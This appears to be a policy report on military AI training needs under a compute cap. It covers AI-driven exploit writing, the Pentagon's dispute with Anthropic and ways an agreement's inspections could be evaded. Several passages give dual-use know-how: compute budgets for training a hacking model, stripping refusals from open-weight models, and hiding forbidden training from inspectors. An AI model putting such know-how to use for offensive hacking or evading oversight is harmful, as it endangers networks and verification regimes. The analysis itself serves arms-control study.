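To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw, for example to take control of the machine. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model so good at both tasks that the company gave it only to selected organizations to help them secure their own software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

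*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a clear jump in writing exploits, although some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In one of the benchmarks, the model is given descriptions of 898 real flaws and has to use each one to run code of its own choice.

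The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model on simulated networks, where an attacker has to break into one machine after another. These tests resemble a military operation more than a single exploit does. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on them. On one network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

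The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, so the organizations may have found more because they searched more. The startup AISLE says some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

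On capped hardware, a state with enough pods could partly make up for an older model by searching more code at once, but writing exploits seems to depend more on model quality.

### Does hacking skill come from general capability?

The most informative experiment comes from Moonshot, whose engineers noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at hacking with more training, although they had not set out to build a hacking model. They traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). They removed both before releasing the model's parameters but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

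Moonshot then measured how often the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, scored 33.3 percent.

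K3.1 Pro kept 48 of the 57 percentage points it would have gained over K3 without the cuts. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of the cuts, because the scores are close to the maximum and the released version failed twice as often as the uncut one. Comparing odds avoids this problem. The released version's odds of success were about 8.5 times K3's, and the security material would have multiplied them by another 2.2. On either measure, most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

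Together with Mythos Preview, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that the ability to write exploits comes mainly from general capability, at least in programming. It doesn't show that a model can learn to hack without any security material, because K3 had already learned from its own training data, and ordinary programming exercises teach debugging, which is much of what an exploit writer does. The benchmark is also Moonshot's own. It is less clear whether other military skills come mainly from general capability, since a model doesn't learn to interpret sonar by getting better at Python.

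If hacking skill comes mainly from general capability, a state can get most of that skill from a general model that a company has trained. But a state without access to good general models could not cheaply get the same skill by training a small specialist model.

Sources also disagree about what kind of training produces the general capability. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi attributes the Mythos jump largely to a renewed ability to make models bigger, which requires the large training runs that a cap is meant to prevent. But according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), K3.1 Pro improved without a new round of initial training, mostly through much more reinforcement learning. Capped pods could do some of that reinforcement learning.

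### What a cyber command might train

Suppose a cyber command took K3.1 Pro and trained it for ten rounds on 10,000 secret exploit tasks. In each round the model makes 64 attempts at every task and writes 200,000 tokens per attempt, or 1.28 trillion tokens in all. K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so the usual rules give:

- Writing the attempts: 2 × 104 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^12 ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP
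- Learning from them: 6 × 104 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^12 ≈ 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is about ten times the MIRI draft's limit on further training of finished models. A pod of 128 H100s at 40 percent of its peak speed could do the learning in six months, and a pod of B300s in about ten weeks, while other pods generated the attempts. An exempted cyber command could therefore, without a frontier-scale training run, build a much better hacking model than the draft would allow anyone else.

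A state might need to train its own frontier model for offensive cyber operations because attackers and defenders work on the same software. If a rival has already used the best model on the market to find and fix flaws in its code, an attacker with that model may find few left, as Mythos Preview did in curl. A company that sells its model widely can't give one customer a lasting advantage. An offensive unit might therefore want a better model than anyone can buy, and only its own government would train one for its exclusive use.

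This is a serious argument, but an attacker has other ways to get ahead. Many organizations take weeks or months to install updates, so an attacker who can quickly write an exploit for a publicly known flaw may not need to find a new one. The attacker can also use more computing power on each target, and may have source code or passwords that the defenders don't know were stolen. If the agreement holds, the rival can't train a stronger model either, so an attacker would still want an advantage but would have less reason to fear falling behind.

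Defenders need a good model more than an exclusive one. Anthropic met this need without a government training run when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations, but a state whose ministries and companies were not selected could not benefit directly.

### Signals intelligence on a national scale

An agency that intercepts a whole country's communications needs a lot of inference. Suppose it collects a billion conversations a day, each 1,000 tokens long. It could screen them all with a small model with 3 billion active parameters and pass the most interesting 1 percent to K3. If an H100 achieves 10^14 FLOP per second, the screening would occupy about 700 chips and K3 another 240, or about eight pods in total. This excludes the chips needed to turn speech into text.

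The main difficulty would be getting the text into the pods. A trillion tokens a day, at 4 bytes each, is 4 TB, and each of the six screening pods would have to receive data about 60 times faster than the proposed 1-megabit link allows. A fast incoming link would solve this, as it would for drone video.

But an agency with this much text might also want to train a model from scratch. After 100 days it would have 100 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the hypothetical frontier run in the hardware example above. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 60 times the draft's upper threshold. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, ten thousand H100s with fast links could do it in about 70 days, but a single pod would need 15 years.

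This use of secret data exceeds the cap more clearly than any other, but it's doubtful that it would be worth the trouble. Telephone calls are repetitive, a general model already knows most languages, and what people say about their plans is soon out of date. An agency could instead look up old conversations when it needs them and use a small part of the collection to teach an existing model the dialect. Unit 8200's chatbot, the best-known project of this kind, used millions of conversations, while this example assumes 100 billion.

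Secret sensor data may be a better reason to train a new model, because commercial models have been trained on very little radar or sonar data. But a model for such data could be much smaller than a frontier language model. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion pieces of sensor data would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft would require the developer to report the run, but a pod of 128 H100s could complete it in less than two months.

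### Codebreaking without training

In September 2026, two engineers broke records in a kind of codebreaking that involves no model training. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure progress with a published list of such numbers. On September 3, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number from the list (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On September 19, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number (2026, *RSA-896*).

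Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the type of chip also used for AI. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. It ran on up to 2,048 GPUs when they weren't needed for higher-priority work, according to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026). Claude helped with the programming, but the factoring itself was ordinary arithmetic, using a method mathematicians have known for decades.

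The time this method takes to factor a number *N* grows roughly in proportion to:

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard as factoring Weis's and would take some 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs. A signals agency with many chips could therefore read a target's old messages if they were protected with 1,024-bit keys. Most systems now use at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number is 3.5 × 10^10 times as hard as the record, and the formula gives the same result. Even with ten million GPUs, this would take about 100,000 years.

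Capped pods could do most of this work. The computers first search for billions of pairs of numbers for which certain calculated values have only small prime factors. The chips can search separately. The computers then combine the pairs by solving an enormous system of equations, which requires fast links between chips. But a system of a billion equations with 250 coefficients each would take up only about 1 TB at 4 bytes per coefficient, and a pod of 128 H100s has 10 TB of memory. If 16 pods together found 1 TB of pairs, each would need about six days to send its share over a 1-megabit-per-second link, and the pod that collected them would need a faster incoming link.

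An inspector who measured only how busy the chips were could easily mistake codebreaking for a training run, and an agency would be reluctant to explain whose encryption key it was trying to break. Codebreaking is therefore a good reason to exempt an agency's computers from inspection, but not to let the agency train a frontier model.

### AI models that find new attacks

A frontier model might also find a mathematical weakness in an encryption method, which could be more useful than any number of chips. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat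 to the public.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American codebreaking and protects secret government networks, had urged the operators of those networks to move faster to newer encryption. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. An agency that stores a rival's messages might one day read years of them if a model found the right weakness in the encryption.

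Some discoveries of this kind aren't useful to spies. In November, Anthropic shared an attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the newer encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, judged it a theoretical advance. According to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards with this attack.

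Codebreaking agencies want to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which requires a model that is very good at mathematics. The companies that have such models don't want them used for this, and Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to both their commercial and internal models to prevent it. The NSA might persuade a company to make an exception, but the agencies of most other countries would have little chance.

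A state could take an open-weight model and train it not to refuse, which takes little compute. But open-weight models may be too weak. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports that K3.1 Pro almost matches the best commercial models on a test of coding agents, but scores 39.4 against a commercial model's 65.8 on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions answered without tools. If this gap persists, codebreaking is a stronger reason than hacking for a state to train its own frontier model.

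### Weapons design and the Genesis Mission

Weapons laboratories have used some of the world's largest computers for decades, mainly to simulate physics. A simulation of an explosion, for example, divides the material into small cells and calculates how the pressure and temperature in each one change over time. Every cell affects its neighbors, so the chips must exchange data constantly.

Suppose a laboratory simulates a cube of a trillion cells and stores 80 bytes for each. The whole simulation takes up 80 TB, so it needs at least eight pods of 128 H100s. If each pod holds a smaller cube with 5,000 cells along each edge, it has to send the data from three of its faces to other pods at every time step:

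3 × 5,000 × 5,000 × 80 bytes = 6 GB

At 1 megabit per second, this takes 13 hours per step, and a simulation can have many thousands of steps. A simulation a tenth of the size would fit into one pod and run normally. Large weapons simulations are thus the clearest case of a mission capped hardware cannot perform, although they involve no AI training.

The machines that run these simulations could also train models. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build two supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Commercial labs can buy the same platform for AI. If negotiators exempted such a machine because it runs simulations, they would also exempt a cluster with fast links that might be able to train a large model.

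The laboratories are also combining simulation with AI. In June, NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle it developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight test faster and more cheaply. An engineer might train a small model to imitate a slow simulation, use it to test thousands of designs, and run the full simulation only on the best ones. Such a model can be far smaller than a frontier language model because it only has to learn one kind of physics.

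The Genesis Mission, which the US government started in November 2025, applies AI to science on a much larger scale. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as an effort to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". By October 2026 it included 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, as Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. These subjects are mostly civilian, though some of the knowledge could also be useful for weapons.

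The program depends heavily on companies. In October, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others contributed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to its consortium, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. The only language model training that the weapons laboratories have described in detail is tuning, such as their joint work on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. As far as the public record shows, they run simulations on their own machines, adapt existing language models to secret data and get frontier models from industry.

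### Automated military research

A sufficiently capable model could plan experiments, write the software for them and improve a design without waiting for an engineer. In a civilian example from Moonshot, K3.1 Pro spent 167 work sessions on a simulated human body that at first collapsed within seconds, and eventually got it to walk for 11.2 seconds. It also corrected 36 errors in how the simulation calculated shoulder muscle forces, according to Maier. A defense laboratory could use a similar agent to develop a missile's flight controls.

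Military research by AI agents consists mainly of inference and simulation, so a laboratory could run many agents on capped hardware. It might still want its own frontier model, because a better model could speed up hundreds of projects, from torpedoes to camouflage. A state using a model one generation behind might notice little difference in any single project but could fall behind in all of them. No other mission benefits so broadly from general capability, and a military planner who expects AI to do most research would probably cite this as the main reason to train a frontier model.

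An agreement could hardly grant this exemption, however. If defense laboratories could train frontier models because better models help with research, the exemption would cover the training runs that the agreement is meant to stop. Automated research into AI raises the same problem, since the laboratory would have to train models to test its ideas.

### Models that no company will build

A state might also have a goal that it can't reveal to a company. For instance, a cyber command might build an exact copy of an enemy's air defense network to train a model to take over the real one. Anyone who saw the copy would learn how much the command already knew about the network. This secrecy is a good reason for the command to do the last stage of training itself. The command would not need a new base model, because the model can learn general programming first and the secret network later.

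The same is true of many models that companies refuse to build. A government that wants a model to choose targets without objecting, or to write convincing propaganda, can often take an open-weight model and change its behavior. It has a bigger problem when a company deliberately leaves out a skill. Moonshot's cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score by only 9.5 points, which a cyber command could probably recover with its own collection of exploits. More thorough cuts, or cuts made at the start of training, might be harder to reverse.

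Public American policy emphasizes adapting and securing access to models more than having the state train them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a national security memorandum from June 2026 tells agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology and to build high-security facilities "to run future AI systems at scale". This suggests that the government expects to get its base models from elsewhere, though a public summary might not mention a secret training program.

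Codebreaking and automated research remain the hardest cases because both depend on the best general model available, which a state may be unable to obtain. Such a state would need about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model of K3's size on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure). Ten thousand H100s with fast links could finish in about three weeks, but one capped pod would take more than four and a half years.

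## Does buying models from commercial labs remove the need for military training runs?

A state that can get the best general model from a company has little reason to train its own. The American armed forces already get their models this way, so a cap on their hardware would remove a training ability they do not seem to use. But a company can refuse to sell, and a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and one of its main suppliers gives some idea of what a military would then lose.

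### A new model every month

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), signed a new AI strategy in which he complained about models "that are months or years old". The department now aims to have the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and is supposed to treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models (Department of War, 2026).

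A military laboratory could meet that standard only by training new models as fast as the commercial labs do, and Hegseth does not propose this. His strategy names seven lead projects, including software agents for battle management, faster simulations and the chatbot portal GenAI.mil. None of their descriptions mentions training a base model, although a classified annex covers further projects. For computing, the department plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing.

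The department previously had its own chatbots, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT, which was government software built around publicly available models. Far more people now use the commercial chatbots, but the department did not give up a military program for training large models when it gave up NIPRGPT.

The files of the open-weight model Kimi K3 would take 144 days to reach capped hardware over the proposed incoming link of 1 megabit per second. Meeting the 30-day target would require a faster link or regular high-speed openings. A pod would need about 5 megabits per second to load the files in 30 days, with no time left for testing, and about 145 megabits per second to load them in one day.

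### What the contracts provide

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued to obtain more than 400 pages of documents about these deals. The labs agreed to provide their best language models, hold exercises with officials, brief them on where the technology was heading, and forecast the risks of future models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with the military's regional commands.

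The department is therefore buying expertise as well as software, and expertise would be harder to replace than chips. The earlier hypothetical run for a model of K3's size would occupy 10,000 H100s for about three weeks. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $13 million, a small part of one contract's ceiling. Most of the difficulty is in finding the researchers, preparing the data and paying for failed experiments. A government that started this work only after its suppliers had refused would probably need years to catch up.

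### The dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute that followed. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that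 AI makes possible.

Hegseth's January strategy then made "any lawful use" standard wording for all the department's AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal category Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

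Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

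Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two laws. On August 27 the court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. But on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which considered the other law, found by two votes to one that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

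The exclusion therefore stands for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it.

### How easily did the Pentagon replace Claude?

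On May 1 the Pentagon agreed with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which supplies Grok) and the startup Reflection AI. By September 10, Michael told reporters, the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and work on the Maven targeting system had moved months earlier. Vincent also quotes him as saying Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either.

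Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a motive to call the switch a success, so the dates are better evidence than his word. The Pentagon had planned to finish the switch by the end of August but ran late because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It had stopped using Anthropic's tools by October 5, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The world's largest military customer thus replaced a deeply embedded model in about seven months, partly during a war, without training its own.

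The conditions for this switch were unusually good. Several American labs make models of similar quality, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The old model also kept working in the meantime, and Central Command used it to find targets in Iran after the president had ordered agencies to stop using it.

The replacement contract with OpenAI also came with limits. A few days after OpenAI signed, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services, Palazzolo reported for The Information. OpenAI says the contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI that sound much like those it had rejected from Anthropic. The contract's section on oversight is entirely blacked out,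 so outsiders cannot tell how strict the restrictions are.

The NSA had fewer suppliers to choose from. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos, the model with exceptional hacking skills, in April, even though its parent department was removing the company's other products. A general chatbot seems to have been easier to replace than the best model for a specialized task.

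Having several suppliers protects a military only if they do not all withdraw for the same reason. Suppose each of three labs has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three withdraw is one in a thousand. But if there is also a 2 percent chance of a scandal or a new law that makes all three withdraw at once, the risk is about 20 times as high. American labs do face some of the same pressures. OpenAI changed its contract within days after its employees criticized the deal and many people uninstalled ChatGPT. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic.

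### What a refusal takes away

A lab that refuses to renew a contract does not necessarily take back the model it has delivered. In May the Pentagon was still arguing in court that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time", in the words of Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic replied that it could not control Claude on classified systems, and by August the government no longer disputed this. The company cannot see the military's prompts, change the deployed model or shut it down. The parameters stay the same until someone installs a new model.

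A military that has its own copy of a model and loses its supplier will miss future versions, and perhaps lose the legal right to use the current one, but the software will keep working. The loss grows with time. A cyber command that lost its supplier just after K3's release would have missed the jump in hacking skill that came with K3.1 Pro 100 days later.

Customers who use a model or data service on a company's servers are in a much weaker position, because the company can cut them off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for Israel's Unit 8200, after the Guardian reported that the unit kept huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon. A state worried about such a cutoff would want its own chips and copies of models, and capped hardware would allow both.

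The two uses that Anthropic refused also would not require a frontier-scale training run, because small models can do most of the work in both. Anthropic restricted Claude's use only by contract and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change the contract, and more computing power would not have achieved that.

Some refusals are part of the model itself. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which studies dangerous germs, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this. If a supplier were unwilling to help, an agency could use a single pod to train an open-weight model to answer such questions.

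If a lab refuses to cooperate, a government could switch to another lab, tune an open-weight model or compel a domestic company to help before training its own frontier model. These options fail mainly when an agency needs the best model for something every lab opposes, such as codebreaking. The risk of refusal is therefore a good reason for a state to keep copies of models and alternatives to them, but a weak reason to run its own frontier lab.

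### The rules for vendors in NSPM-11

Trump's response to the dispute supports the same conclusion. In June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can stop, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, and that no one can substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. They must also be able to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors quickly.

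Another clause allows agencies to "develop AI technologies internally" if security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. This is the clearest legal basis in the public documents for a government training run, but it is an exception to the general rule of adapting existing technology. It also covers a small sonar model as much as a frontier language model.

An agency could comply with the vendor rule by running models on machines it controls, including capped pods, but some kinds of cap would conflict with the rule. An international authority that included rival states could degrade American military AI if it had the power to lower the number of chips that may work together or to let the chips' licenses expire. A slow network link gives no one else that power, because the owner can switch it back at any time. The owner's control makes this kind of cap easier to reconcile with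 NSPM-11, but also easy to abandon.

### Where other states get their models

The American experience does not apply everywhere, because few countries have several frontier labs. The table is a judgment based on public information.

| State | Main source of large models | Main threat to the supply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Several domestic labs | A lab refuses certain uses |
| China | Domestic labs, many with open-weight models | Labs stop publishing their best models or run short of chips |
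| France | Mistral, with tuning on a military supercomputer | Mistral falls behind |
| United Kingdom | Mostly American companies | A company or the US government ends access |
| States without strong labs | Open-weight models | No newer models to download |

Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek, and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had already presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Tenders show what units want to buy, not how well it works, but they suggest that China's forces, like America's, start from models that companies have trained.

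DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so a Chinese military unit can run them on its own machines without asking the company. Chinese military researchers earlier adapted Meta's Llama, although its license prohibited military use. A Chinese lab would also find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse its government openly, because a 2017 law requires organizations to support intelligence work. China therefore has even less reason to build a separate military lab, as long as its companies can train good models. For the same reason, other governments might doubt that a Chinese commercial lab is independent of the army.

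France has gone further toward self-sufficiency than most middle-sized powers. Its defense AI agency, AMIAD, can tune Mistral's models on the classified supercomputer Asgard. Under a cap, Mistral could still train new models at its own sites if the agreement allowed it, and Asgard could run and adapt them. But France could no longer fall back on Asgard for a large training run if Mistral failed or was bought by a foreign company.

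Britain relies more on foreign companies. In 2025 its defense ministry signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for secure cloud services, including systems with no connection to the internet. A cap on its military hardware would have little effect on Britain, because its armed forces have announced no plan to train a frontier model. But its supply depends on the American government as well as on the companies, because a president who can order every federal agency to drop a supplier might also stop a supplier from serving an ally.

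Countries that use open-weight models can keep them indefinitely but have no say in how later models are trained. When Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, every military that planned to download the model got the weaker version.

### If labs may keep training under inspection

An agreement could let commercial labs keep training new models under inspection, up to some limit on computation, and pass the finished models to the armed forces. That limit would have to be far higher than the MIRI draft's, because the example run for a model of K3's size would use about 19 times the computation at which the draft bans training.

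Capped hardware would suit this arrangement well. Foreign inspectors would work at the commercial data center, away from the secrets held at the military one. New models would keep arriving, so the Pentagon could still try to meet its 30-day target. The labs would have to leave classified data out of their inspected runs. The training data for a special version such as Claude Gov would also show inspectors what the government wanted the model to do, so agencies would need to carry out that last stage of training on their own pods.

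A harder problem is what the armed forces might send back to the lab. Labs can train new models on text that other models have written. Suppose a government exempted 10,000 H100s, and each could write 2,790 tokens per second, as in LMSYS's test with DeepSeek R1. Together they could produce 30 trillion tokens in about 12 days, as much text as the hypothetical run for K3 would need. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so this would take:

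2 × 37 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

None of that computation would appear in the lab's own records. Limiting each pod's outgoing data to 1 megabit per second would stretch the 12 days to about 11 weeks but would not prevent the transfer. An agreement could prohibit such transfers, and inspectors with access to the training data would have a fair chance of noticing trillions of tokens with no clear origin.

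This kind of agreement would also need rules about who may buy the models. If American labs supplied only the American military and its allies, other states would be giving their rivals an advantage by accepting the same limits. They would probably ask for access or for the right to train their own models under inspection.

### If all frontier training stops

Under thresholds as strict as the MIRI draft's, the labs would have no new frontier models to sell. Every military would keep the models it already had, and the 30-day target would become meaningless. Lacking a training cluster would matter much less to a military, because no rival could lawfully train a better model either.

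An agency could keep using old models, connect them to new documents, and update them with further training. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, training on 100 billion tokens of new text would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a week on a pod of 128 H100s. Under the draft's general rules, the agency would have to report such a run but could get permission for it. The exemption would remove the reporting requirement too, unless negotiators kept it.

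A freeze would favor whoever was ahead when it began. The United States could keep the best closed models on its classified networks, while a country that relied on downloadable models would stay months behind for good. That country might demand a copy in exchange for signing, or try to steal one. A thief could send K3's files over a 100-megabit connection in about 35 hours. The same transfer would take months over a capped pod's slow outgoing link.

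The exempted computers would also become the most likely place for models to keep improving. The cyber command in the earlier example could do ten times as much further training as the draft allows, using ordinary pods and a lot of reinforcement learning. Military models might slowly become the most capable in the world while commercial labs, under inspection, made no progress. Buying from labs is therefore irrelevant under a freeze, and tuning on exempted hardware is more dangerous.

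### If a lab trains secretly for the state

A government that wanted a forbidden model could leave its military hardware capped and ask a lab to train the model in a commercial data center. If the lab had computing equal to a million H100s, inspectors could account for 99 percent of it and still miss the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, enough for the three-week run in the earlier example. A cap on defense computing would therefore achieve little without thorough inspection of commercial data centers.

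Commercial and military AI work already overlap. Contractors would operate the government data centers that the Pentagon wants to build, and lab engineers work inside military commands. If a government could call a commercial building a defense site whenever inspectors were about to find a violation, it could use the exemption to hide cheating. An agreement would need a fixed list of exempted sites, and inspectors would have to confirm the cap at each one before its exemption began.

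The exemption would also let an agency run the finished, forbidden model in the pods for years, because nobody outside could see what the pods were doing. Negotiators could require a device on the incoming link that checks each model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from its files, against a list of permitted models. The device could do this without reading any prompts. Moving a fully tuned model between pods would trigger the device, because tuning changes the fingerprint. Adapters leave the base model's files unchanged, but the device would have to let the adapters through.

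Employees are another obstacle to this kind of cheating. A secret training run would involve many engineers, and staff at American labs have recently been willing to oppose their employers and the government in public. Details of the Anthropic negotiations reached newspapers during the talks. A state with its own military lab could choose cleared staff and keep them in a secure facility. A military's dependence on commercial labs therefore makes frontier training somewhat harder to hide in countries where companies can refuse and employees can speak out. Other states would have little reason to count on this in a country where refusing is dangerous.

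## Can one limit be loose enough for the missions and tight enough to block frontier training?

No single limit can both allow the missions and block frontier training, but a combination might. An agreement could separately limit the size of each pod, the data leaving it and the total number of exempted chips. Together, these limits could make it impractical to match the largest known training runs while leaving most missions possible. They could not enforce thresholds as low as the MIRI draft's, because a single pod large enough to be useful can exceed them.

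Nearly everything a defense ministry might ask for also helps with training. More memory lets a pod hold a larger model, but full training needs that memory too. More chips let more agents work at once, but those agents can also write training text for a new model. A faster outgoing link would let an agency move a tuned model between pods, but it would also carry gradients.

### What a pod and a fleet could train

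The calculations in this section assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 40 percent of its peak. In a year, a pod of 128 then performs:

128 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That already exceeds 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft bans all training. A pod of 128 B300s is about 2.5 times as fast and would perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about the same figure for training DeepSeek-R1, which they count among the near-frontier models of 2025.

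The largest training runs are far bigger. Epoch AI lists the run for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Labs may have exceeded that in 2026 without publishing enough for an estimate, since Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. One more year at that rate would give 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which the table uses as a guess for the largest run of 2026.

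The table shows how long a state would need for training runs of different sizes if it removed the cap and linked its chips freely. Arms controllers call this *breakout time*. The last row is the fleet estimated earlier for half a million people using agents heavily.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP (the draft's ban) | 1.9 × 10^25 (a model of K3's size) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 2.5 × 10^27 (guess for 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
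| 128 (one pod) | 7 months | 12 years | 310 years | 1,500 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 weeks | 4 years | 20 years |
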